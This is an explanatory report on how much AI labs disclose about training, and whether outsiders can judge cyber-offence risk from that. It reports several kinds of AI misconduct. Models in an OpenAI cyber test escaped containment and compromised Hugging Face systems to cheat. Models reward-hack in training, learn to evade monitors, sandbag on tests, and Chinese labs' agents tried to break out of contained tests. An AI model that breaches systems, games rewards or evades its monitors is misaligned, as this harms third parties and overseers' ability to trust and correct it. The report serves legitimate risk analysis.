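# Whether AI labs' safety reports disclose enough about training for outsiders to judge cyber-offence risk

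## What safety reports are and what outsiders want to learn from them

In an AI safety report, a company that trains one of the most capable AI models describes the dangerous abilities it tested for, the results, and the safeguards it put around the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind all publish these reports. One danger they cover is cyber-offence risk, which is the chance and size of harm from attacks on computer systems, whether a user directs the model or the model acts without authorisation. Skill at finding software flaws helps defenders as much as attackers, so labs tend to restrict who can use it rather than remove it. Outsiders who want to judge the risk have to start from what the lab chose to publish.

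Safety reports are uneven in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the most capable model the company had broadly released, covers many kinds of safety test at length. But its section on data and training has only three short paragraphs, one of which is about comparing scores with those of earlier models. Whether outsiders can judge cyber-offence risk from such reports depends on which report they read, which part of the risk they are judging, and how much disclosure counts as enough.

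### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a lab sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become due. The lab sets them before it knows how its next model will turn out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the large labs belong, lists the usual parts of a framework in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026): naming the main risks, setting the thresholds, testing models against them, and adding safeguards when a model crosses one. Labs write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

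A system card, which some labs call a "model card", describes one model and is published with it. Labs also amend cards after release. OpenAI added six entries to the Astra card's change log within four weeks, one of which clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. This information about training affects how much outsiders can rely on the test scores.

The card is the public report of an internal review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile a Capabilities Report with the test results and a Safeguards Report on the protections. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Independent evaluators take part where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and where such testing is "available and feasible".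 The company promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for deploying. It promises other context about a model's development only if that context was decisive in the decision to deploy, and it reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety.

A risk report covers a company's models as a whole at one date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish one every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, and to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's specialists draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The public gets a redacted version. Anthropic gives its training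 methods as an example of what it may redact, but promises to disclose that each redaction exists. The table of contents of its February 2026 report lists one appendix simply as redacted.

Outside review of a risk report is required only if one of the models has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". Anthropic defines that to mean a reader "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The company's own officers, its board or the trust decide whether a report fits that description. The trust can also ask for a review on its own initiative, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

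METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but thought the argument overlooked a way the danger could arise earlier. So a reader can have adequate information and still reject the reasoning. That section did not concern cyber-attacks.

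Timing limits what outsiders can learn from all of these documents. A system card comes out with a release, so it gives no warning about a model that is still in training or used only inside the lab. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes the full version, a "safety case" of the kind used in aviation, as something OpenAI is still building towards.

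### Training and software flaws in brief

A model's abilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, code and other data, and picks up facts and patterns from them, including whatever they contain about computer security. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model towards attempts that scored well. An RL environment is a task together with its tools and scoring program. A simple one might contain a broken piece of software and a set of checks, with a reward when the checks pass.

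The scoring program measures only what its designers thought to measure, and a model can sometimes earn the reward in ways they did not intend. Reward design, the choice of what to reward or penalise, therefore affects how a model behaves as well as what it can do. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Carter Musheno observes that training disproportionately improves abilities that are easy to check, such as coding. He gives this as one reason why cyber threats have arrived faster than biological ones.

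An N-day is a publicly known software flaw, often with a fix available that some users have not installed. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. Nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum's survey treats finding and exploiting zero-days as a major step up in danger. The distinction also matters for interpreting test scores. A model's pre-training data may have included public write-ups of an N-day, so success on it could partly reflect recall. Recall is a much less likely explanation if nobody had described the flaw before the test.

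### Three estimates inside one risk

"Cyber-offence risk" combines three estimates that rest on different evidence.

Capability is what the model can do when it is properly prompted and equipped and has enough attempts. Labs measure it through elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full ability. OpenAI's framework calls for the highest system settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The result therefore differs, by design, from what ordinary users experience.

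Misuse after safeguards is the harm a hostile person could still achieve with the product as sold. Under OpenAI's framework, a lab might claim that the model refuses and resists attempts to persuade it otherwise, that monitoring catches abusers before they do much damage, or that the people who get access are trustworthy. The harm also depends on the attacker. Musheno pictures each actor as having already built some rungs of a ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing ones. The same model may help a novice a lot but add little to what a state agency already has, so an estimate of misuse has to specify the attacker.

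Unauthorised action is the risk that a model attacks something nobody asked it to attack, even without a hostile user. It depends on the model's propensity (what it tends to do unprompted) and on containment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, obtaining information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse and unauthorised action as separate pathways to harm and notes that unauthorised action can occur during internal development as well as after release.

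The three are connected, since a model too weak to attack anything is low-risk on every count. OpenAI's framework accepts a lack of autonomous capability as one possible argument that a misaligned model is safe. The developer of a highly capable model can't use that argument, and has to base its case for safety on safeguards and the model's conduct. Protection against one pathway may not protect against the other. For example, vetting customers reduces misuse but doesn't stop a model from attacking from inside its developer's own training systems.

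### Where the labs draw the line

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds. A model meets the "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A High model needs strong safeguards before external release or large-scale internal use.

"Critical" also has two alternative conditions, and meeting either is sufficient:

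- Equipped with tools, the model can find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working exploits, across many well-defended and important real systems, with no human stepping in.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new attack strategy against well-defended targets and carry it through from start to finish.

The exploit condition covers finding and using flaws, and the strategy condition covers planning and running an operation. A model could in principle meet one without the other. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not the lab plans to release it. The 2025 text adds that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

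In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and explained this in terms that match the exploit condition. Besides automated benchmarks, it described expert-led work on a browser and an operating system. The framework relies on OpenAI's "holistic judgment" to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well those two represent the rest.

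Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The misalignment threshold could cover some unauthorised cyber activity, but only as sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. An earlier version of the policy included a cyber capability, described roughly as significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated and destructive attacks, for instance by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. The nearest equivalent now is a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet a Californian law, under which Anthropic sorts models into capability tiers for cyber-offence and other risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the August 2026 report still left cyber-attacks out of its core threats.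 He said he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that in practice the company needed to deal with them.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in January 2026 that Google DeepMind's threshold is "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. This is harder for outsiders to check than OpenAI's wording, under which an evaluator can at least try to see whether a model produces a working exploit without help. Added expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are, what they could already do and how well their targets defend themselves, which a test score doesn't measure. The forum concedes that the whole industry has a similar difficulty, because terms such as "significant" uplift leave each developer to decide what qualifies.

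### Who is asking, and what would be enough

Outsiders differ in what they can see. A public reader sees only the published text. An evaluator with model access, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can test how the model behaves, but the tests don't show which data and rewards produced that behaviour. A regulator or auditor could inspect internal records, including the training record, if law or contract gives it that power. Anthropic's external reviewers fall somewhere in between. They receive a nearly complete risk report and may publish criticism of it, but not confidential details such as a model's architecture or size. Anthropic's policy describes their task as assessing a report rather than testing a model.

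Musheno recommends that developers disclose enough about methods and limitations to allow auditing, without helping attackers or exposing trade secrets. "Enough" can mean at least three things here.

A safety report discloses enough to check the lab's decision if a competent reader can tell whether the evidence supports the lab's conclusion about its threshold. Anthropic's definition of a significantly redacted report is close to this standard. The standard is easier to meet when the lab concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, because a few solid demonstrations can provide strong evidence. A conclusion that the model falls short depends on what the tests did not find, so the reader also needs to know how thoroughly the lab tested.

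A report that discloses **enough to bound the error** lets the reader work out how far the true level could lie from the reported one, in either direction. Contamination, the overlap between training data and test questions, can push a score above the model's real ability. Weak elicitation can push it below, as can sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. That is useful, but someone deciding whether a hospital network is safe needs an upper bound. Anthropic's page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes its October 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though the company thought the resulting error was probably small.

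An outsider who wants to forecast the next model's capabilities would want to know what drove recent progress. OpenAI's framework already depends on forecasts, because it asks for extra safeguards on models that the company expects to reach Critical as well as on those that have. The interval between High and Critical can be short. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. A larger pre-training run, more reinforcement learning, more security tasks among the training environments and better tools at test time would each suggest a different rate of future progress.

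The labs themselves find risk hard to judge, even with the full record. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin allowing for a sixfold scale-up, but the company conceded in 2024 that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. In August 2026 it reported being less sure than before about the risks of an unreleased system it calls Model 2, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). When test scores no longer reflect gains in capability, forecasters have to look at what went into the training.

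## How training produces offensive cyber skill and conduct

A model can gain cyber skill in four ways during training. Pre-training supplies knowledge about code and security. Reinforcement learning on security exercises turns that knowledge into practised skill. Training on ordinary programming and other long tasks can build skills that carry over to attacks. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also develop a habit of attacking the systems around a task, which affects its conduct as well as its skill.

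A lab can combine all four in one model, which makes their effects hard to separate. Much of the public evidence about the size of these effects comes from experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

### Security knowledge from pre-training

A public report of a software flaw typically includes the faulty code, an explanation of what goes wrong, and the fix. A model that learns to predict many such reports learns how the three relate and can sometimes apply that knowledge to code it has never seen.

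Developers can add extra security writing during mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data between pre-training and reinforcement learning. *MiST* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers generated synthetic training text from a small collection of high-quality documents: reports on flaws and threats, catalogues of weaknesses and attack types, material from day-to-day security operations, and defensive guidance. They mixed in unrelated data so that the model would keep its general abilities. The share of original security documents in the data could therefore badly understate how much security training a model received.

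Some indirect evidence suggests that public security writing teaches reusable methods. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, tested six models on 658 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a purpose-built system to recover a hidden string called the flag. For 150 challenges, they had a solution written by a human competitor. When they put these solutions in the prompt, with the flags removed, the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. Weaker models gained more in relative terms. The success rate of the open-weight Qwen3-14B rose from 12.9% to 21.1%, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 36.2% to 46.4%. The models read the solutions at test time, so the experiment doesn't measure what pre-training on the same text would add.

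### Practice on tasks that a program can check

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its open-weight models of that name, gives an unusually full account of reinforcement learning. For each task, the model makes 16 attempts and a program scores them. The difference between each score and the average of the 16, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt.

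If one of the sixteen attempts passes and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 1/16, or 0.0625. The passing attempt has an advantage of 0.9375 and each failure has one of −0.0625, so the success counts fifteen times as much as any single failure. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, so Xiaomi discards it.

Reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes succeeding. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%. Readers therefore can't infer much about the resulting skill from a long list of difficult security environments unless they also know how often the model solved them at the start. Developers can compensate for rare success by rewarding partial progress. *Mastermind* (2026) gives graded credit for milestones on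 CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it.

Security suits this kind of training because a program can often check the result, such as whether a flag is correct or whether software fails in the described way. The rewards also determine whether the model practises attack or defence. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, lists rewards for progress in an attack, keeping a service running and recovering from an incident.

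Xiaomi's cyber tasks resemble CyberGym. Large programs can crash in many unrelated ways, so to avoid rewarding the wrong crash, Xiaomi accepts an attempt only if the crash matches the recorded type and location of the target flaw. Xiaomi describes the skill of triggering these crashes as a foundation for developing exploits, but a working attack requires more than a crash.

Two smaller experiments measured what reinforcement learning added. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) trained a model on computer-generated cryptography puzzles and tested it on picoCTF, a public set of challenges in six areas of security. The share it solved within eight attempts rose from 10% to 18%. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compared a security-specialised model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score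 rose from 39.4% to 49.1% on one threat-intelligence test and by 5.8 points on another. Both tests measure analytical skills that are just as useful to defenders.

### What a few hundred examples can add

Most of the open experiments use a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning. Researchers collect records of successful attempts, including the reasoning, commands and results, and train a model to imitate them. This still depends on a checkable goal, because researchers use the check to choose which attempts to keep.

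*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this without running any real challenges. It gathered 6,188 written solutions from past competitions, leaving out the competitions used in its tests. One model then played the competitor while another, which could see the solution, imitated the computer's responses. *CTF-Dojo*, by the same team, ran real challenges in isolated containers and kept 486 successful attempts. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned public records of flaws into tasks and discarded those that existing models could solve directly. It had GLM 5.2 attempt the rest with a written procedure for analysing flaws, then trained its own smaller model, OpenAegis, on the successful attempts.

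| Experiment | Model trained | Training examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-8B | 9,464 simulated attempts | 323 CTF challenges | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-32B | 9,464 simulated attempts | 323 CTF challenges | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-8B | 486 real attempts | 323 CTF challenges | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | 486 real attempts | 323 CTF challenges | 22.0% | 31.9% |
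| CyberFactory | Qwen 3.5 397B | Successful attempts by GLM 5.2 | CyberGym, one hour per task | 29.6% | 58.1% |

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Cyber-Zero used almost twenty times as many as CTF-Dojo, but its 32-billion-parameter model scored only 1.5 points higher than CTF-Dojo's. The CTF-Dojo model's score rose almost linearly as the number of examples increased from zero to 486, so the experiment doesn't show where the gains would level off.

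The CTF gains are modest in absolute terms. Training with CTF-Dojo raised the number of challenges the 32-billion-parameter model solved from 71 to 103. Half of the 32 additional solves came from a collection pitched at high-school level, and only five came from the one drawn from professional competitions. These challenges are far easier than the attacks on well-defended systems that OpenAI's thresholds describe.

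OpenAegis improved more, and on real software. It also overtook the model that produced its training examples, GLM 5.2, which solved 43.3% of the CyberGym tasks in the same hour, or 46.5% in fifteen minutes with the written procedure. An outsider therefore can't assume that a model will be no more capable than the one that taught it. But OpenAegis was trained on the same type of task as those in CyberGym, so its score is weak evidence about any other stage of an attack.

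*Feyospace-v1* (2026), from a little-known lab, reports a smaller gain on CTF challenges, from 21.28% to 28.19% for Qwen3.6-35B. It also reports that, before training, a model working on CyberGym submitted one candidate after another and used the checker's responses to guide its search. After training, the model needed fewer submissions. If that carried over to real attacks, defenders would have fewer failed attempts to notice.

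These results matter for any open-weight model, because others may train it further after release. A report that describes the model at release can't show the effect of the few hundred security examples they might add later.

### What carries over from ordinary programming

Finding a flaw in a large program and fixing one both involve reading unfamiliar code, running it, interpreting errors and revising a plan over many steps. Better programming skill therefore probably improves cyber skill at least somewhat.

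The CyberFactory results offer some support for this, because keeping track of a long job is a general skill, and doing it better raised OpenAegis's scores on a security test. OpenAegis solved 52.1% of the CyberGym tasks when it kept the full history of its work in view, and 58.1% when it condensed that history into a summary as space ran out. On long tasks, the scores were 40.2% and 48.7%.

Narrow training can reduce offensive cyber skill. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a family of models that other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5 coding models on software repairs. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7% of the CTF challenges, against 23.2% for the model it came from. After both were trained on the Cyber-Zero examples, the repair-trained model scored 26.3% and the original 27.9%. The same training raised the 7-billion-parameter version from zero to 16.7%, which suggests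 that it had at first been unable to work with the unfamiliar tools. Training on repairs had apparently tied these models to one way of working without adding anything useful for security.

Xiaomi tried to avoid that problem by varying the harness, the software through which a model issues commands and sees results. It trained a model on four simple harnesses and tested it on three others. Average success on programming tasks in the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%. So outsiders can't judge well how skills will transfer from the amount of programming practice unless they also know how varied it was.

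Even with a detailed report, it is hard to tell how much of a model's cyber skill transferred from coding. Coding made up 68% of the tasks in Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, and cybersecurity only 4%. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 94.0% on CyberGym, up from its predecessor's 40.0%, and 17.8% on ExploitGym, which requires working exploits, up from 0.2%. However, the two generations differ in more than their reinforcement learning tasks, and the final scores come after a further stage that combines the skills of several specialised models. Xiaomi also shows the model's score on an in-house cyber test rising during reinforcement learning. But the coding and cyber tasks ran together, and separating their effects would take a second run without the cyber tasks.

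The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 95.1% on CyberGym, slightly above the Pro model, but only 6.0% on ExploitGym, about a third of the Pro model's score. CyberGym tests the kind of task both models had practised, while ExploitGym tests turning flaws into attacks. These results fit the idea that exploitation depends more on general ability, though two models are weak evidence.

### How cheating can teach a model to attack

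Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a reward in an unintended way. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training strengthens this behaviour just as it would strengthen a real solution. In a programming environment, the model is meant to work out how to fix the code, but it could also find the answer elsewhere in the environment or interfere with the tests.

Models often find such routes. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied existing answers in two sets of training environments and two public tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers another large training run, reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, including public ones that had leaked their answers. Xiaomi used a separate "hack agent" to search its environments for leaks before training, fixed the leaks it found, and repeated the search until the agent found no more. Many of the leaks were ones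 Xiaomi had not seen in training.

Reward hacking is linked to cyber-offence through the kind of weakness the model learns to look for. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that discover and target flaws in the set-up or scoring of a task while pursuing its goal. An agent that succeeds at this has practised searching a computer system for something its owner failed to protect, and has learned that doing so is rewarded even though nobody asked for it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which helped OpenAI's models cheat on a test, at least resembled this behaviour.

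One could object that most of the recorded cases are mild compared with breaking into another company's servers. Xiaomi's examples mainly involve looking up a fix that the project's maintainers had already published. A programmer should do that in ordinary work, and it counts as cheating only because the task was to work out the fix independently.

The main question is whether mild cheating in training generalises to worse misconduct. *Avalon-M1* cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that reward hacks learned in real coding environments led to broader misconduct, including sabotage. The frequency of cheating in training is therefore relevant to the risk of unauthorised action, but the finding doesn't show how much a given amount of cheating raises that risk. An outsider would want to know what kinds of cheating went unpenalised, as well as how much.

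How quickly cheating spreads depends on the training setup as well as the starting model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on small coding models and marked the point at which at least half of a model's attempts were cheating. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. With the same starting model, the timing changed with the learning rate, the number of attempts per task and the order of the tasks. Moving from easy tasks to hard ones made cheating worse. By choosing a better order, the researchers trained for 96.6% longer before at least half of the attempts were cheating.

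### A worked example of penalties

Whether cheating pays depends on how the reward treats it. In an invented example, success earns 1 point. An honest attempt succeeds with probability 0.05. A shortcut succeeds with probability 0.6, but a detector catches it half the time and subtracts a penalty λ. The honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.05, and the shortcut has one of

0.6 − 0.5λ.

Honest work earns an average reward of 0.05, and the shortcut earns more than that for any penalty λ below 1.1. Even a penalty of 1, equal to the whole reward for success, is too weak, because the shortcut still earns 0.1 on average, twice as much as honest work.

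More generally, if *s* is the shortcut's chance of success, *h* the honest chance and *d* the detection rate, training favours the shortcut while the penalty λ is less than (*s* − *h*)/*d*. Two labs could both announce a penalty of 2. If the first detects half of all shortcuts, the average reward for a shortcut is −0.4 and training favours honest work. If the second detects a fifth, the average reward is 0.2 and training favours cheating. The detection rate alone isn't enough either, since at 50% a penalty of 1 fails to deter shortcuts and a penalty of 1.2 works. An outsider with access to the finished model could estimate *s* and *h* on similar tasks, but λ and *d* are in the training record.

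The formula also shows why hard tasks are risky. If honest attempts succeeded 35% of the time, a penalty above 0.5 would be enough. But security tasks at the edge of a model's ability have low honest success rates by definition, so they need a larger penalty.

Some developers cancel the reward for a detected shortcut but add no further penalty. Xiaomi does this in its programming tasks, where it treats a confirmed hack as an ordinary failure. In the example, if shortcuts that work are as likely to be detected as those that don't, cheating under this policy earns 0.6 × (1 − *d*), which stays above 0.05 until the detector catches about 92% of shortcuts.

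Comparing expected rewards has some predictive value, even though real models don't calculate them and training can only strengthen a shortcut that the model happens to try. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a small coding model's results after training were in line with the comparison. With a simulated detector that made random errors 10% of the time, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8 and honest attempts about 1.25, and the detector suppressed cheating at least as well as realistic ones of similar accuracy. The model learned to evade the realistic detectors, so the detection rate *d* fell during training. A lab that measured *d* only before training would have overestimated the strength of its penalties.

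### What developers of open-weight models publish

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not always the training method. Yang and colleagues complained in August 2026 that the leading open-weight models, from the GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek teams, had strong cyber skills but came with no reproducible account of how to train them. In their comparison, GLM 5.2 solved 43.3% of the CyberGym tasks and Kimi K2.7 solved 51.7%. Without the training records, outsiders can't tell how much of that performance came from training on security tasks and how much from training on general coding.

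Xiaomi's report discloses much more. It gives the mix of tasks, the check for its cyber tasks, the cost of the reinforcement learning ($2.6 million for the Pro model) and the treatment of cheating. Xiaomi has also published training logs and a set of environments. The 4% figure is cybersecurity's share of the tasks. Its share of the computing could have been quite different, because the average length of an attempt varied by a factor of 90 between data sources. The report is less specific about pre-training, where it gives the total amount of text and lists the kinds, such as web pages, books, papers and code.

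Xiaomi reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run. This is reassuring if the checks missed very little. With about 25,000 attempts per training step, there could still be up to 500 confirmed cases per step. The figure also excludes any cheating the checks missed, so an outsider can't use it to work out *d* or how many undetected shortcuts earned a reward.

Publishing a training environment lets outsiders look for mistakes that they couldn't find in a summary. *Avalon-M1* reports that Xiaomi's public coding environment still contained reference solutions that a model could reach, despite Xiaomi's repeated searches. The public version may differ from the one Xiaomi trained on, so this doesn't prove that MiMo-V2.6 learned from those solutions.

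A developer may also not control how much it can publish. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that Chinese labs' technical papers from 2026 describe agents cheating and trying to break out of contained tests, while many of the labs withhold details of internal safety tests. Z.ai, which makes GLM, took down a public list of flaws that its model had identified and said that future findings would go through state databases. According to the article, a lab's managers, and the officials above them, decide whether a serious incident appears in a paper.

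### What each training fact would change

The table shows which part of the risk each fact relates to. The direction of each effect follows from the evidence above, but nobody has measured most of these effects in models as capable as those of the largest labs.

| Training fact | Risk estimate it would move | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of security writing and code in pre-training and mid-training, including synthetic text | Capability | Up with a larger share; success on publicly known flaws also becomes weaker evidence of skill at finding new ones |
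| Filtering of security material out of that data | Capability | Probably down, though later fine-tuning could restore some of the skill |
| Number of security environments in reinforcement learning, and how often the model solved them at the start | Capability | Up with more tasks that the model sometimes solves; little change from tasks it never solves |
| Type of security environment | Capability, and through it misuse | Up most for the practised task, so practice at building exploits is more worrying than practice at triggering crashes |
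| Amount and variety of general coding and long-task training | Capability, including forecasts for the next model | Up if the training is varied; narrow training may add nothing or lower test scores |
| Penalty for cheating, together with the detection rate | Unauthorised action | Down if the penalty exceeds (*s* − *h*)/*d*; up if it falls short |
| Filtering of leaks from environments, and the share of attempts confirmed as cheating | Unauthorised action | Down with thorough filtering; up with a high share of cheating; a low share reassures only if the detector misses little |
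| Late fine-tuning on security examples | Capability and misuse | Up |
| Late fine-tuning to refuse requests for attacks | Misuse after safeguards | Down while the developer controls access; much less for open-weight models, which users can retrain |

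## What labs publish about training data

OpenAI has published two descriptions of Astra's training data, one in the system card and one on a European Union form. Neither states how much security writing the data included, how much OpenAI filtered out, or whether the company added security examples late in training.

### One sentence in the Astra card

The Astra card is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of such documents. Its two paragraphs on training total about 110 words, and only the first, a single 23-word sentence, is about data. In that sentence, OpenAI says it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. In the second paragraph, it explains in general terms that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer.

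Both paragraphs would fit almost any recent OpenAI model, and the sentence on data even begins "Like OpenAI's other models". They therefore can't help a reader distinguish Astra from a model with little cyber skill. The section doesn't mention security data, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI used none, because the company could have written the same sentence after training on a large specialised collection or only on what an ordinary web crawl picks up.

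In the card's opening summary, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several changes, including one to the composition of its pre-training data. So the company adjusted the data partly to change the model's conduct, which bears on the risk of unauthorised action. It doesn't explain in the summary what data it added or removed.

OpenAI is more specific about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. It had attacker models write such prompts, some of them about cybersecurity, and used them to train and test Astra. In each test with a fixed set of prompts, half came from an attacker that had produced no training data, so readers know that good results don't come only from practice against the same attackers. A similar statement about security exercises would help readers interpret a capability score, and OpenAI could make it without publishing any exercises.

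### Seven pages for the European Union

European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release, is a completed seven-page standard form. Many of its questions help copyright holders find out whether a company used their work and whether its web crawler follows requests not to visit a site. No question concerns computer security, and OpenAI doesn't raise the subject, but several of the answers are relevant to cyber risk.

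**Size.** The form offers three bands for the amount of text, and OpenAI ticked the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of one. The band has no upper limit, so it covers 100 trillion tokens as well as 11 trillion. A large total suggests broad knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of the text is about security. If a developer had gathered 10 billion tokens of security writing, or roughly 7.5 billion words, that would be only 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens, and the developer could double that amount without changing any answer on the form.

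**Source code.** OpenAI lists source code among its types of text, alongside web pages, reference works and technical documentation. A model must be trained on a great deal of code before it can find flaws in it, so the entry confirms that Astra had the basic material. Readers could already assume this because Astra is sold for programming. The amount of code that came with a history of security repairs would be more informative, but OpenAI gives no figure for code of any kind.

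**Common Crawl**, a free public archive of web pages, is the only dataset that OpenAI names and the only part of the training data that outsiders can examine. A researcher could search the archive for a published account of a particular flaw, or for the solution to a security exercise. Finding such a page would show only that Astra might have been trained on it, because OpenAI filters its data and doesn't identify which parts of the archive it kept. Not finding one would prove even less, because OpenAI has many other sources.

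**OpenAI's own crawler.** Of the other sources OpenAI names, GPTBot is the one it describes at most length, and it may be the largest. OpenAI says the crawler collected data from about March 2013 to May 2026, a period that covers thirteen years of public reports about software flaws. The form asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI gave kinds of site, such as technical repositories, government resources and community sites. Public databases of flaws would fit that description, but without the domain names, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI crawled them or the well-known archives of exploit code. OpenAI also states that it did not design GPTBot to get past paywalls or open password-protected pages, so the crawler is unlikely to have collected data from closed forums where criminals trade tools.

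OpenAI confirms that it obtained private data from third parties and describes it as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". That description is too broad for outsiders to tell whether the data includes security material, such as a security company's incident reports.

**User data.** OpenAI may have trained Astra on individuals' use of ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, depending on their privacy settings. Codex sessions resemble cyber work more closely than most web pages do, because they can record a long programming job from start to finish. Some of those users were presumably testing the security of their own systems, and a few may have been attacking somebody else's. OpenAI doesn't disclose the volume of this data. It reports filtering out personal information, but doesn't say how it treats sessions about security.

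**Synthetic data** is training material that AI models generate. It may be the most important entry on the form for cyber risk, because training on a skilled model's output can transfer its skill, as happened with GLM 5.2's output in the CyberFactory experiment. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators. The index by Free Systems dates these models to March, April and July 2026, so all three came out after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability.

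OpenAI also used unnamed internal and third-party models to produce examples in areas where specialised data is scarce. It lists coding, reasoning and safety among the purposes, but not security. Security would be an obvious candidate for this method because complete records of successful attacks on well-defended software are rarely published. OpenAI doesn't say in the form whether it used the method for security.

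**Commissioned data.** OpenAI and its vendors also create training data, for example by having experienced professionals produce examples of real office work. Small amounts of such data can matter, as the 486 examples in the CTF-Dojo experiment did. If each were 50,000 tokens long, they would total about 24 million tokens, or one part in 400,000 of a 10-trillion-token training set. Outsiders can't detect a collection that small from the total size alone.

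OpenAI removed duplicates from its training data and filtered it for quality and "safety", but doesn't define safety. It also screened for illegal content using keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers (programs that sort documents automatically). If the safety filter removed working exploit code, Astra must have gained more of its cyber skill in later training. If the filter removed only other kinds of harmful material, it probably had little effect on that skill.

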